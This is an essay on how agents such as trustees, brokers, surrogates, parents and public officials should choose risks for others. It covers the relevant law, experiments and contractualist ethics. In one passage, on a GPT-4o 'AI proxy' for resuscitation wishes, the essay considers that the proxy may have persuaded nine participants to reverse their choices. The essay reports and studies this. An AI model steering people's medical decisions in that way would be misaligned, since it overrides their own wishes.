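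Most states had adopted the prudent man rule by the middle of the twentieth century. *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017) explains that courts applying the rule came to treat whole classes of investment as "speculative" and assessed each investment on its own. They also tended to judge in hindsight. In 1931, for example, a New Jersey court said that everyone had known in August 1929 that a crash was almost sure to come, and that the executors of a man who died that month should therefore have sold his shares.

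A simple example shows what is wrong with assessing each investment separately. Suppose a trustee has $100,000 and can buy shares in an umbrella maker, shares in a sun-cream maker or a government bond. The returns over the next year depend on the weather and on whether the stock market crashes:

| Investment | Wet year (45%) | Dry year (45%) | Crash (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella shares | +30% | −10% | −40% | 5% |
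| Sun-cream shares | −10% | +30% | −40% | 5% |
| Half in each | +10% | +10% | −40% | 5% |
| Government bond | +3% | +3% | +3% | 3% |

Each company's shares have a 55% chance of losing money. Splitting the money equally between them reduces that chance to 10% without lowering the average return. Suppose the trustee does this and the year is dry. He makes $15,000 on sun cream and loses $5,000 on umbrellas, so the trust is $10,000 better off. A court that examined the umbrella shares separately could still find that purchase reckless and order him to repay the $5,000, so to be safe he would buy the bond.

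The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law from 1994, ended this way of judging trustees. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reprints its rules with the drafters' comments. A trustee must consider each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and no type of investment is imprudent in itself. He must also diversify, unless special circumstances, such as a wish to keep a family business, mean that the trust is better off if he doesn't. So the umbrella shares, which are imprudent on their own, may be prudent if he also buys the sun-cream shares. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff report that every American state has now adopted the prudent investor rule, and the version in Utah Legislature's *Standard of care* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, has the same test.

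Diversifying removes the risk from the weather, which economists call idiosyncratic risk because it is particular to one investment. It can't remove the risk of a crash, which economists call market risk because it affects both companies. The trustee still has to choose between the mixed shares and the bond, and the choice depends on his attitude to risk. If he is risk-neutral, he prefers the shares, which return 5% on average against the bond's 3%. If he uses Buchak's formula with the risk function p², the shares score only −40 + (0.81 × 50) = 0.5%, so he prefers the bond.

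The model law requires a trustee to choose a level of risk that suits the trust. The drafters explain that a trust to support an elderly widow of modest means can tolerate less risk than one that accumulates money for a rich young heir. This difference mainly reflects the beneficiaries' circumstances rather than their attitudes to risk. Even if the widow loves speculating and the heir hates it, she would suffer more from a loss. The example leaves open how much weight the trustee should give to the chance of that loss.

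The duty to diversify allows a trustee to be cautious or roughly risk-neutral on a beneficiary's behalf, but normally not risk-seeking. A risk-seeking trustee with the risk function √p would rather put everything into umbrella shares, which he scores at about 15%, than split the money equally between the two shares, which he scores at about 7%. The model law normally forbids this, whatever the beneficiary is like. The settlor can change the rule in the terms of the trust, and the beneficiaries can excuse a trustee who departs from it if they are all capable and well informed.

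Trustees seem to adjust the risk they take to suit the trust. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff studied banks that manage trusts and used the average size of each bank's trust accounts as a rough measure of how much risk those trusts could bear. After states adopted the new rule, the banks bought more shares, except for the quarter of banks with the smallest average accounts. This fits the drafters' intentions, but it doesn't show that any bank chose the right level of risk, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff don't claim it does. We also can't tell from the size of an account whether the bank asked the widow how she felt about losing money.

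### Advisers who must ask about risk

Financial advisers do have to ask about a client's tolerance for risk. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has applied since 2020 to brokers who make recommendations to ordinary investors. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given her "investment profile", which includes her age, finances, goals and risk tolerance. The broker must also consider whether a series of recommendations is excessive, even if each one looks acceptable by itself.

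"Risk tolerance" can mean how much someone could afford to lose or how much risk she is willing to take. A cautious millionaire could afford a large loss but doesn't want to risk one, while a bold pensioner would enjoy the risk but might lose her home. The profile covers both the customer's finances and her willingness, but the regulation has no formula for combining them. The obvious policy is to go by whichever is lower, so that the broker doesn't recommend more risk than the customer wants or can afford. The pensioner may then get more cautious advice than she would like. This is easier to accept when the broker only advises her, because she can reject the advice and tell him to buy the risky fund anyway.

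A client has less protection if her adviser trades for her without asking each time. Sitkoff (2013) argues that American agency law may treat such an adviser as a fiduciary, and that an adviser who ignores this possibility does so "at his peril". If he breaches his duty, the client can claim compensation for what she lost or failed to gain. She can instead make him hand over any profit from the breach, or the fees she paid him.

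The second remedy matters for the cautious woman whose adviser secretly gambled her £100,000 and turned it into £150,000. She has no loss to claim for, but if American law applied and a court found that he had breached his fiduciary duty, she could keep her winnings and demand her fees back. The court would then recognise that he had wronged her without deciding whether she was worse off.

### Patients who cannot decide

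In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock rank three guides for medical decisions. If the patient left clear instructions while she was competent, her doctors and family should follow them. If she left none, whoever decides for her should choose as she would have chosen, which is called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the person deciding should choose what is in her best interests.

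English law doesn't follow this order. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must determine that person's best interests. They must consider the person's past and present wishes, especially anything written down while the person had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the decision. They must also consult family and carers where practicable and appropriate. The government's explanatory notes to the Act state that this is an objective test, not substituted judgment, and that no factor has priority over the others.

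Under other sections of the Act, doctors must follow a valid advance refusal of treatment that covers the situation, but they only have to take a written request for treatment into account.

English courts have since given more weight to the patient's view. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the purpose of the best interests test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, but that his wishes need not prevail. An English doctor may therefore use much of the same evidence as someone exercising substituted judgment and still reach a different decision.

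Suppose a man of 60 is unconscious with a damaged artery. Without an operation he will live for about 10 more years. The operation will either give him 20 years or kill him. He values each year equally, and he can't wake up before the surgeon has to decide. He left no instructions, but he had spent most of his weekends at the racetrack, betting on outsiders. If his risk function is √p, the options look like this when the operation has a 40% chance of success:

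- No operation: 10 years
- Operation, on average: 0.4 × 20 = 8 years
- Operation, as he would score it: √0.4 × 20 ≈ 12.6 years

The surgeon should operate under substituted judgment but probably not under best interests, because the operation would shorten the patient's life by two years on average and most people would think the risk not worth taking. The best-interests standard requires her to consider his love of risk but weigh it against the likelihood that he will die during surgery.

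The disagreement arises only at some levels of risk. The gambler would want the operation if its chance of success was above 25%. A risk-neutral surgeon would operate above 50%, and a cautious one with the function p² only above about 71%. All three would favour operating at 80%, and none would at 20%. At 60%, the two surgeons disagree even if both sincerely want what is best for him, because the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give to the worst outcome. The best-interests standard therefore leaves the surgeon free here to use a range of attitudes to risk, including her own, although it is often described as the objective alternative to substituted judgment.

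Substituted judgment is difficult too, because the man may have bet only what he could afford to lose. Putnam's trustees could learn something from how the settlor had invested but nothing from how he might have played the lottery, and a surgeon should be similarly careful about drawing conclusions from the man's bets. An earlier choice of a dangerous operation over a safe treatment would be much better evidence, as would his having told his wife he would rather die in surgery than wait for the artery to burst. Even then, she could misjudge what he would want this time.

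If he were awake, his choice would need much less defence. Under the opening principles of the Act, set out in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s1* (2005), an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity. If the surgeon offered the operation at 40%, he could accept it, and nobody could overrule him for being reckless. Once he is unconscious, the same recklessness becomes one consideration among many. English law seems to let a person make unwise choices for himself but not fully pass that right on to whoever chooses for him. This explains why the Act requires doctors to ask whether he will recover capacity, since he can decide for himself if the decision can wait until he wakes up.

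### Children in research

When a gambler falls unconscious, others can consult a lifetime of choices, but a five-year-old has no such history, so her parents can't discover what risks she would have accepted as an adult. Parents have considerable freedom in everyday life and may let her ski or climb trees. They have much less when researchers want to enroll her in a study, because other people may get most of the benefit.

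The American rules appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) and apply to research that the US Department of Health and Human Services conducts or supports. An institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of studies, places each study in one of four categories:

| Risk to the child | What must justify it | Parents' permission |
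|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal | No special benefit required | One parent may be enough |
| More than minimal, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives | One parent may be enough |
| A minor increase over minimal, with no direct benefit | Vitally important knowledge about the child's own condition | Both parents, with some exceptions |
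| Anything else | A chance to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem for children's health or welfare | Both parents, with some exceptions |

Studies in the last category also need approval from the head of the department, who must consult experts and allow public comment. The conditions for the third category were still in force in June 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit*.

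Suppose researchers want to sample spinal fluid from healthy children to study a disease that none of them has. If the board thinks the risk is more than minimal, the study can't go ahead under any of the first three categories, even if every parent consents. A mother who is unusually bold or cares a great deal about science can volunteer for such a study herself, but she can't volunteer her daughter on the basis of her own attitude to risk.

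If the board thinks the child is old enough to agree, the researchers usually need her assent as well. The rules define assent as active agreement, so her silence isn't enough. But the board can waive this requirement if the study offers an important benefit to her health that she can't get elsewhere. Her refusal therefore counts most when the research is meant to benefit other people.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines a minimal risk as one no greater, in probability and size, than the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. It doesn't specify whose daily life. If researchers could use each child's own daily life as the standard, they could expose children from a violent neighbourhood to more danger than children from a quiet one. The University of Washington's *Minimal risk* policy avoids this by using the daily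 life of the general population. That seems right, because the danger a child already faces doesn't make it fairer for researchers to add more, just as being sent by her employers to clean infected rooms didn't make it fairer to infect Ms. Carrion in a trial.

The third category is less strict about this. It requires the study to involve experiences similar to those the child already has or can expect, so a child with leukaemia might have an additional bone marrow sample taken where a healthy child could not. This is sensible in that she already knows what the procedure is like. But her familiarity with it doesn't reduce the pain, and a sick child has usually been through more than enough already.

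### Why should the rules differ?

One explanation is that some principals choose their agents. The aunt picked her nephew, so she can set his limits, and the law has little reason to protect her from her own instructions. The children in *King v Talbot* didn't pick their father's executors, and no child picks her parents. It makes sense for the law to impose more limits on people whose power didn't come from the person who bears the risk, and to let a settlor relax the trustee's duties because the money was his to give. That last reason is less convincing once he is dead and his widow has to live on what remains after the trustee's losses.

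A principal who can object also needs less protection. The pensioner can reject her broker's advice, and the aunt can dismiss her nephew while she is well. Trust beneficiaries may have to go to court, and young children can do almost nothing. A patient under anaesthetic can't object either, but Buchanan and Brock would still have his doctors take large risks if he would have wanted that. Unlike a young child, he has already formed an attitude to risk. This matters when someone can't speak, because others can then try to find out what she would say.

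The law hasn't always allowed more risk when money can repair the loss. Courts spent more than a century telling trustees to avoid shares, even though a trustee can repay lost savings, while surgeons performed operations that often killed people. This was probably because surgeons had no safe alternative and the courts thought trustees did. The courts were partly wrong, because inflation can ruin someone who holds only bonds, as the commentary to the 1994 model law points out.

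Compensation also covers fewer losses than it appears to, because a trustee has to repay a loss only if he breached his duty. If he invests prudently and the market crashes, the beneficiary has no claim against him, though she is as poor as if he had lost the money recklessly. Putnam thought this was necessary because no sensible person would agree to be a trustee if he had to guarantee the results. So liability for a breach is a good reason for a trustee to follow the rules, but not a reason to take more risk within them.

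The rules on children depend more on who gets the benefit. A parent may agree to a dangerous experimental treatment that offers her daughter the best chance of recovery, but not to the same danger in a study that can only help strangers. For the same reason, trustees may take market risk for a beneficiary but may not risk her money to help a friend. An adult can be generous with her own safety or savings. Someone acting for her needs better evidence that she would want to be generous than that she would want to take a risk for her own benefit, because that risk at least gives her a chance to gain.

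## How do people choose when the risk falls on someone else?

An agent who is legally required to follow the principal's known wishes, or to take the care of a prudent person, may still misjudge what the principal wants or care less about the principal's losses than about her own. Economists and psychologists have studied what people actually do, mostly by offering them gambles for small sums of money. To tell whether a person is more cautious with a stranger's money than with her own, researchers first need to measure how cautious she is with her own.

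### Ten choices between two gambles

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, asked people to choose ten times between a safer gamble, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row of the list, both gambles have a 10% chance of paying the higher prize. The chance rises by ten percentage points in each row until the higher prize is certain. Half of the rows are enough to show the pattern:

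| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Safer gamble, on average | Riskier gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person takes the safer gamble in the first four rows and then switches. Risk-averse people switch later and risk-seeking people switch earlier. For example, under Buchak's formula, someone who values every dollar equally takes the safer gamble six times with the cautious risk function p², but only twice with the bold function √p.

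Clatterbuck and colleagues report that, depending on the condition, 56–81% of Holt and Laury's participants were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% were risk-seeking. So someone who knows nothing about a stranger can guess that the stranger is probably somewhat cautious, but that guess will often be wrong.

The size of the prizes also mattered. When Holt and Laury repeated the choices with prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large, people became much more cautious if they could really win these sums, but raising imaginary prizes had no significant effect. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar result from 1980, when Binswanger offered gambles to farmers in India, some of them worth more than a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk-averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose.

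Even real prizes may not make people choose carefully in experiments on choosing for others. A woman who picks a gamble for a stranger knows that he will get any money it pays. But she won't get any of it herself, so she may give the choice no more thought than she would give to an imaginary prize.

### Bolder or more cautious?

Some experiments have found that people take more risk for others. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) describes a 2011 experiment by Chakravarty and colleagues in which management students in India filled in lists of gambles like Holt and Laury's, once for themselves and once for other, randomly chosen participants who made no choices of their own. The students were significantly more cautious for themselves, and some sought risk with the other person's money. A second experiment, in which students bid in sealed auctions, had a similar result.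 Chakravarty and colleagues concluded that the students did not seem to be trying to match the other people's attitudes to risk.

Other experiments have found the reverse. In 2009, Reynolds and colleagues asked people to choose between a safe and a risky option, first for themselves and then for a group. Participants chose the risky option more often for themselves than for the group.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Each effect size measures how far choices for oneself differed from choices for someone else. Overall, there was no difference. A second meta-analysis, by Polman and Wu (2020), found that any average difference is very small.

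People may choose differently for others than for themselves even when the average difference is near zero, because boldness in some settings can cancel out caution elsewhere. One factor is whether the choice involves gains or losses. Suppose a man can take $50 for certain or toss a coin for $100. Alternatively, he receives $100 and must either give back $50 or toss a coin to decide whether he gives back all of it or none. The possible results are the same, but the second version sounds like a choice between losses. In financial decisions, Batteux and colleagues found that people took fewer risks for themselves than for others when the choice involved gains, and more when it involved losses. In medical decisions, they found a difference only for losses.

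*Risk preferences in surrogate decision making*, by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, suggests that people feel an outcome less when it happens to someone else, which would explain the financial results. The appeal of a sure gain and the dread of a sure loss both affect them less, so they may choose better for others than for themselves. This could be useful in an adviser whose client panics whenever the market falls.

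Guilt can instead make people more cautious when they expect to feel responsible for what happens to someone else. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports Polman and Wu's explanation that people feel worse about causing a bad outcome for another person than they feel good about causing a good one. This may be why a father who buys risky shares for himself puts his daughter's savings in the bank. Few experiments with strangers and small sums are likely to produce that much guilt.

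### When the choice costs the agent something

Agranov and colleagues think many of these experiments have a basic flaw, because participants who don't care about the stranger have no reason to choose carefully when the choice doesn't affect their own money. They therefore made participants weigh the stranger's prospects against their own money.

Suppose a participant would be equally happy with $9 for certain or a 50% chance of $18.50. The researchers double both amounts and make a stranger the recipient. They ask her for the smallest amount she would take for herself instead of letting the stranger have $18 for certain, then ask the same about a 50% chance of $37 for the stranger. If she answers $6 and $4, she values the sure sum more than the gamble when the stranger receives it, although she valued the original two equally for herself. She is therefore more cautious for the stranger than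 for herself.

The experiment took place online in March 2025, with 267 American adults in the final analysis. Each worked through 20 lists of choices, some of them about delayed payments. One participant in five received a bonus that depended on one of these choices, picked at random. The researchers classed 54 people as selfish about gambles because they repeatedly preferred any chance of money for themselves, however small, to money for the stranger. Everyone also chose for a stranger in the usual way, at no cost. The results for those who were not selfish were:

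| | Costly choice, 50% gamble | Costly choice, 80% gamble | Free choice, 50% gamble | Free choice, 80% gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious for the stranger | 45% | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Equally cautious | 31% | 33% | 12% | 8% |
| More cautious for themselves | 24% | 28% | 63% | 56% |

The same people seemed more cautious for others under one method and bolder under the other. Agranov and colleagues trust the costly choices more because those results were more consistent and better predicted the answers to a further question. But in that question, participants also chose between their own money and a gamble for the stranger, so it resembled the costly choices more than the free ones.

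The costly choices also need careful interpretation. The researchers multiplied the stranger's payments by 1.5 or 2, and Holt and Laury's work suggests that larger prizes make people more cautious, whoever receives them. The effect may be small here, since Holt and Laury multiplied their prizes by at least 20.

A more serious worry is that a participant who gives up only $4 for the stranger's gamble may be looking for a reason to keep her money. In a 2016 experiment that Agranov and colleagues describe, Exley found that people were less willing to give up money for a charity when the charity would receive a risky gamble, because the risk gave them an excuse to be selfish.

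Agranov and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to each person's answers and classed 81% of participants as more cautious for the stranger, far higher than the 45% and 39% in the table. The model assumes a participant values x dollars at x raised to some power, with one power for her own money and another for the stranger's. A lower power means more caution. But the model has no separate term for how much she cares about the stranger, so someone who values his money less than her own will also tend to get a lower power for him. The percentages in the table seem more reliable because they don't depend on this model.

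Which method is more useful depends on the agent. A son who pays for his mother's care must weigh her prospects against his own money, as participants did in the costly choices. A salaried surgeon earns the same whichever operation she performs, so her decision is more like the free choices. Legal rules on loyalty exist largely to keep trustees and other fiduciaries from facing the son's conflict of interest.

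### Can relatives predict what a patient would choose?

Participants in these experiments chose for anonymous strangers, so they could only guess what risks the strangers would accept. Relatives know much more, but *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong et al., 2026) reports that people who make medical decisions for patients misrepresent the patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

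A coin toss would correctly predict whether a patient would accept a treatment half the time, so being right two-thirds of the time is not very impressive. If 70% of patients in a certain condition would refuse the treatment, a doctor who had never met any of them could be right 70% of the time by assuming that they would all refuse.

People sometimes make the wrong choice for someone even though they know what that person wants. A man in Sim and colleagues' study said that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. Polman and Wu found a similar gap in their meta-analysis. In a sentence that Thoma quotes, they write that people's predictions of what others would decide are "relatively unrelated" to the decisions they make for them, so better predictions won't help much if agents don't act on them.

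Even someone who correctly predicts a patient's choice may know little about her attitude to risk. A woman might refuse an operation because she dreads the worst outcome, because she overestimates its likelihood, or because she would hate the life that a successful operation would give her. Her husband could predict her refusal without knowing why she would refuse. He might then wrongly predict her response to a safer operation, which she might accept if she only feared the danger but would still refuse if she hated the life it would give her.

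### Handing the prediction to a machine

If a doctor who knows what most patients want can predict a patient's choice as well as relatives can, a computer with more detailed information might do better. A proposed program called the patient preference predictor would estimate what an unconscious patient would choose by using the choices of people who resemble him, for instance in age, sex and religion. A personalised version would use a language model trained on the patient's own writings and records.

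The first kind of predictor would work badly for people with unusual attitudes. If 70 out of 100 similar patients would refuse an operation and the program has no other information about them, it will predict that all 100 would refuse and be wrong about 30. Buchak's objection to imposing a risk on a stranger because most people would accept it applies here too. A personalised predictor could avoid this by learning that a particular man always liked long odds, though it would still have to determine whether he liked them in surgery as well as in gambling.

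Sim and colleagues tested something closer to the personalised version with 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68. They built an AI proxy using GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Participants told the proxy which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations in which their heart might stop, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. Each time, they decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart it before seeing what the proxy recommended and why. The researchers added their feedback to the proxy's instructions for the next situation.

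The AI proxy's recommendation matched participants' original choices in 56 of 75 cases, or about 75%. In another nine cases, it recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they accepted its recommendation after reading its reasons. Participants therefore said they agreed with the proxy in 65 cases, or about 87%.

A much simpler method would have done almost as well. In the individual answers published by Sim and colleagues, most participants wanted resuscitation in the first situation, where they were likely to recover, while opinion was more divided or negative in the other four. A rule that chose resuscitation for everyone in the first situation and for nobody in the others would have matched 52 of the 75 choices. With so few people, the model's four extra matches could easily be luck. Newer models may do better, but a fair test should compare them with a simple rule like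 this as well as with relatives.

The nine changes of mind are harder to interpret. The AI proxy may have identified something about these participants' values that they had overlooked. One woman said it gave her words for feelings she couldn't express herself. But it may also have just persuaded them to change their minds. An unconscious patient couldn't tell anyone which had happened, because she couldn't read the proxy's reasons or object to them.

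Participants also disagreed about what the AI proxy should be allowed to do. One woman said she would trust it over a doctor, and sometimes over relatives who wanted her to live no matter what. Another trusted it because she had trained it herself, but wanted a human witness to the process. A man thought the decision was too painful to leave to a machine. Sim and colleagues suggest a role between a tool and a proxy, in which the system would tell family and doctors the patient's recorded wishes but not make the decision.

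A widowed mother in the study chose resuscitation in four of the five situations, although she knew it often fails. She wanted her children to know they had tried, so that they wouldn't feel guilty. A program given only her views on pain, cost and survival would probably have gotten her wishes wrong, and a doctor who thought the attempt was hopeless might have too.

### Is a correct prediction enough?

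A common objection to using a program to predict a patient's choices is that even a perfectly accurate program would not be exercising the patient's autonomy. If it correctly predicts that he would refuse an operation, he still hasn't refused it. In Enoch's terms, the prediction can help him get treatment that fits his values (nonalienation), but it can't give him the final say (sovereignty).

This is right, but a daughter's guess isn't his decision either, however well she knows him. It can matter whether he chose her to decide for him. He may have chosen her because he wanted someone who loved him to make the decision, even if a program would predict his wishes better. He could also choose the program. If he did so while competent and understood how often it went wrong, he would have exercised his sovereignty over who decides, though not over the particular operation. The objection is strongest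 when a hospital uses a predictor on a patient who never agreed to it.

His agreement could also go out of date. Nine of the 15 participants in Sim and colleagues' study changed at least one of their stated preferences during a single workshop. Several said their answers would depend on whether their children had grown up. One woman said her confidence in the AI proxy would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it. The same concern applies to a husband who last discussed the matter with his wife twenty years ago.

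### Does it matter that people don't defer?

Thoma points out that only the permissive answer avoids accusing people of regularly failing in their duties. That is a reason to take the answer seriously, but not a strong one. People regularly drive too fast, and that doesn't mean they have no duty to slow down. Similarly, if a man agrees to a dangerous operation on his wife, knowing she would refuse it, he can't defend his choice by saying that many husbands would do the same.

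Most of the experiments can't show that anyone broke a duty to defer, because the participants didn't know the strangers' attitudes to risk and had promised them nothing. They come closer to testing the other half of Buchak's risk principle, under which agents should be cautious when they don't know what risks the principal would accept. Even when measured by the costly method, 55% of participants were no more cautious for the stranger than for themselves in the 50% gamble, and 61% in the 80% gamble, though some of them may already have been cautious enough when choosing for themselves.

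In a 2012 experiment by Harrison and colleagues, as described by Agranov and colleagues, people chose gambles for themselves and voted on gambles for their group. Their choices and votes did not differ significantly until they learned how risk-averse the other members were. They then became more cautious for the group than for themselves. So people sometimes change their choices when they know more about those they are choosing for, though voting in a group is different from choosing for one person.

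If close relatives are wrong about a patient's wishes a third of the time, a duty to defer to those wishes can't require relatives to get them right. Thoma's version requires only a best guess after reasonable steps to find out, and the most obvious step is to ask the patient while she can still answer.

A patient's choice could depend on how her doctor describes the options. Suppose Thoma's patient has 20 years left, before any losses from treatment. Her doctor could say that Treatment 1 will certainly leave her with 18 years, while Treatment 2 has a 90% chance of leaving her with 20 and a 10% chance of leaving her with 2. Or he could describe the same treatments as a certain loss of 2 years and a 10% chance of losing 18. If she chooses Treatment 1 when he describes the years she would keep and Treatment 2 when he describes the years she would lose, he doesn't yet know which attitude to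 risk he should defer to. He could give her both descriptions and let her think about why her answers differ. If she is already unconscious and her family remembers only one conversation, it would help to know how the doctor put the question.

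## How should one choose when many people share the risk?

A doctor with one patient can ask her which treatment she wants. Someone who chooses for many people at once may find that whatever protects one of them endangers another. Suppose gas is building up at a chemical works and the manager has a minute to release it. If she vents it to the north, it will drift over a cottage, and the one man inside will have a 0.9 chance of dying. If she vents it to the south, it will drift over an office, and each of the hundred people inside will have a 0.01 chance of dying. The expected numbers of deaths are:

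- North: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- South: 100 × 0.01 = 1.0

Venting the gas over the cottage would cause fewer expected deaths, but many people think the manager should vent it over the office. The gas would probably kill the man in the cottage if vented there, while each person in the office would very probably be fine if it were vented over them. It seems wrong to put one man in so much danger to lower the expected number of deaths by 0.1.

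Venting to the south may appeal partly because it gives a better chance that nobody dies. If the hundred risks are independent, that chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, compared with 10% for the cottage. But suppose the gas will enter exactly one of the office's hundred rooms, and nobody can predict which. Each person's risk is still 0.01, but one of them will certainly die. Anyone who would still vent to the south must care about how the danger is divided among people, as well as how many die.

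Health officials sometimes have to choose between treating a few people in great danger and slightly reducing a small danger for everybody, which may prevent more deaths. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes this as a tension between two plausible principles, that we should save the greater number and that we should save those most at risk.

### Justifying a risk to each person

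Contractualism is the moral theory that most supports the man in the cottage. As Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's well-known version holds that an act is right if and only if we can justify it to everyone, which we can do when it follows from a principle that no single person could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so they can't add their complaints together.

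Suppose we can either save a woman's life or spare any number of other people a mild headache. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, would let her die if there were enough headaches. A contractualist would save her, because nobody else has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

This is straightforward when everyone knows what will happen, but when they don't, contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, and they discount each complaint by the probability that the harm won't happen. On this view, the man in the cottage has a complaint 90 times as strong as any office worker's, so the manager should vent the gas to the south. Ex post contractualists compare people's complaints about how they actually end up. If one of the office workers is sure to die, that person's complaint is as strong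 as the man's would be, even though each worker's risk was small beforehand.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante form with a set of cases that Rüger retells. A virus will kill a million children unless the authorities produce a vaccine, and they can produce only one of these:

- **Vaccine 1** saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because it doesn't work. The risks are independent.
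- **Vaccine 3** leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is useless for 1,000 others, whose names everyone knows because they share a rare genotype.

Vaccines 2 and 3 are each expected to leave 1,000 children dead. Vaccine 2 gives each of a million children an independent 0.1% risk of death, so the chance that none of them dies is effectively zero. An ex post contractualist therefore treats the two vaccines much alike and prefers Vaccine 1 to both, since a child left with a paralysed leg has a weaker complaint than a child who dies. An ex ante contractualist ranks Vaccine 2 first, because a child facing a 0.1% risk of death has a weaker complaint than a child certain to be left with a paralysed leg, and ranks Vaccine 3 last.

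Frick's main argument for this ranking starts with a single child. Suppose death is worth 0 to her, life in full health 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. If she were the only patient, a doctor who cared about her would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children, so it would be odd to choose Vaccine 1 just because there are a million of them. If the authorities choose Vaccine 2, they can tell the parents of any child who dies that they did what was best for that child as far as anyone could know. They couldn't say this to any of the parents if they chose Vaccine 1.

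Frick concludes that contractualists should accept the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that if one option gives everyone a higher expected utility than any other option does, we should choose it. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects it. Scanlon once took the ex post view but changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

A cautious parent would probably agree with Frick too. Under Buchak's formula with the risk function p², Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999² × 10 = 9.98, still far better than Vaccine 1's 8. To prefer Vaccine 1, a parent would have to give a 99.9% chance of full health a weight below 0.8, and most people would call that unreasonable. The authorities can therefore choose Vaccine 2 without knowing much about anyone's attitude to risk.

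### Does it matter who the victims are?

In Frick's view, the identified children under Vaccine 3 have a much stronger complaint than the unlucky children under Vaccine 2, because the authorities know which children will die and not just that some will. Rüger mainly objects that this gives too much importance to what the authorities happen to know.

He changes the story so that doctors have tested every child for the rare genotype and found exactly 1,000 who have it, but their computer fails before they can tell anyone the names. Vaccine 3 would still do nothing for the same 1,000 children. But as far as anybody knows, each child's chance of being one of them is now 0.1%, as under Vaccine 2. An ex ante contractualist who rejected Vaccine 3 must now permit it, although only the state of a database has changed.

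Frick can't reply that luck has yet to decide who dies under Vaccine 2, whereas under Vaccine 3 the children's genes have already decided it. The probabilities in his argument reflect only what people know, and he thinks the difference between the two kinds of chance is morally unimportant.

Frick discusses a similar case, in which doctors could identify the doomed children only with a very expensive test. He thinks they may skip the test and give the vaccine, because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend to learn more about each child. That seems reasonable. But suppose a technician offers to recover the lost names for free. Knowing the names wouldn't save anyone, since the authorities can still produce only one vaccine. If the choice is between Vaccines 1 and 3, reading the list would oblige an ex ante contractualist to switch to Vaccine 1, leaving every child with a paralysed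 leg. Until someone reads the list, each child has better prospects if it stays unread (9.99 against 8). So the ex ante contractualist seems to have a reason to stop the technician.

A defender of Frick could accept this, since there are often good reasons for not knowing names. Examiners, for instance, mark scripts anonymously to avoid favouring anyone. But the authorities would be avoiding the list because 1,000 families on it would have an unanswerable complaint.

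In another of Rüger's examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the others of very thick glass. We must tell the villain either to fire at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or to fire at the other 25, which will disfigure those hostages but not kill them. If we refuse, he will kill everyone. Disfigurement reduces a hostage's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, both forms of contractualism require us to save her. But now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither we nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage's expected well-being is:

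- Fire at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62
- Fire at the other 25: (25/26 × 9.5) + (1/26 × 10) ≈ 9.52

Ex ante contractualism now implies that we should let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see how painting the glass could make that right. He also argues that ex ante contractualism involves adding up different people's harms, which contractualists are supposed to avoid. The verdict changes with the number of hostages, which supports his argument. With 20 hostages, the same calculation would favour saving the person in the ordinary box, and with 22 or more it would favour letting the villain kill them. A utilitarian would switch at the same point, when the others' small losses add up to more than one life.

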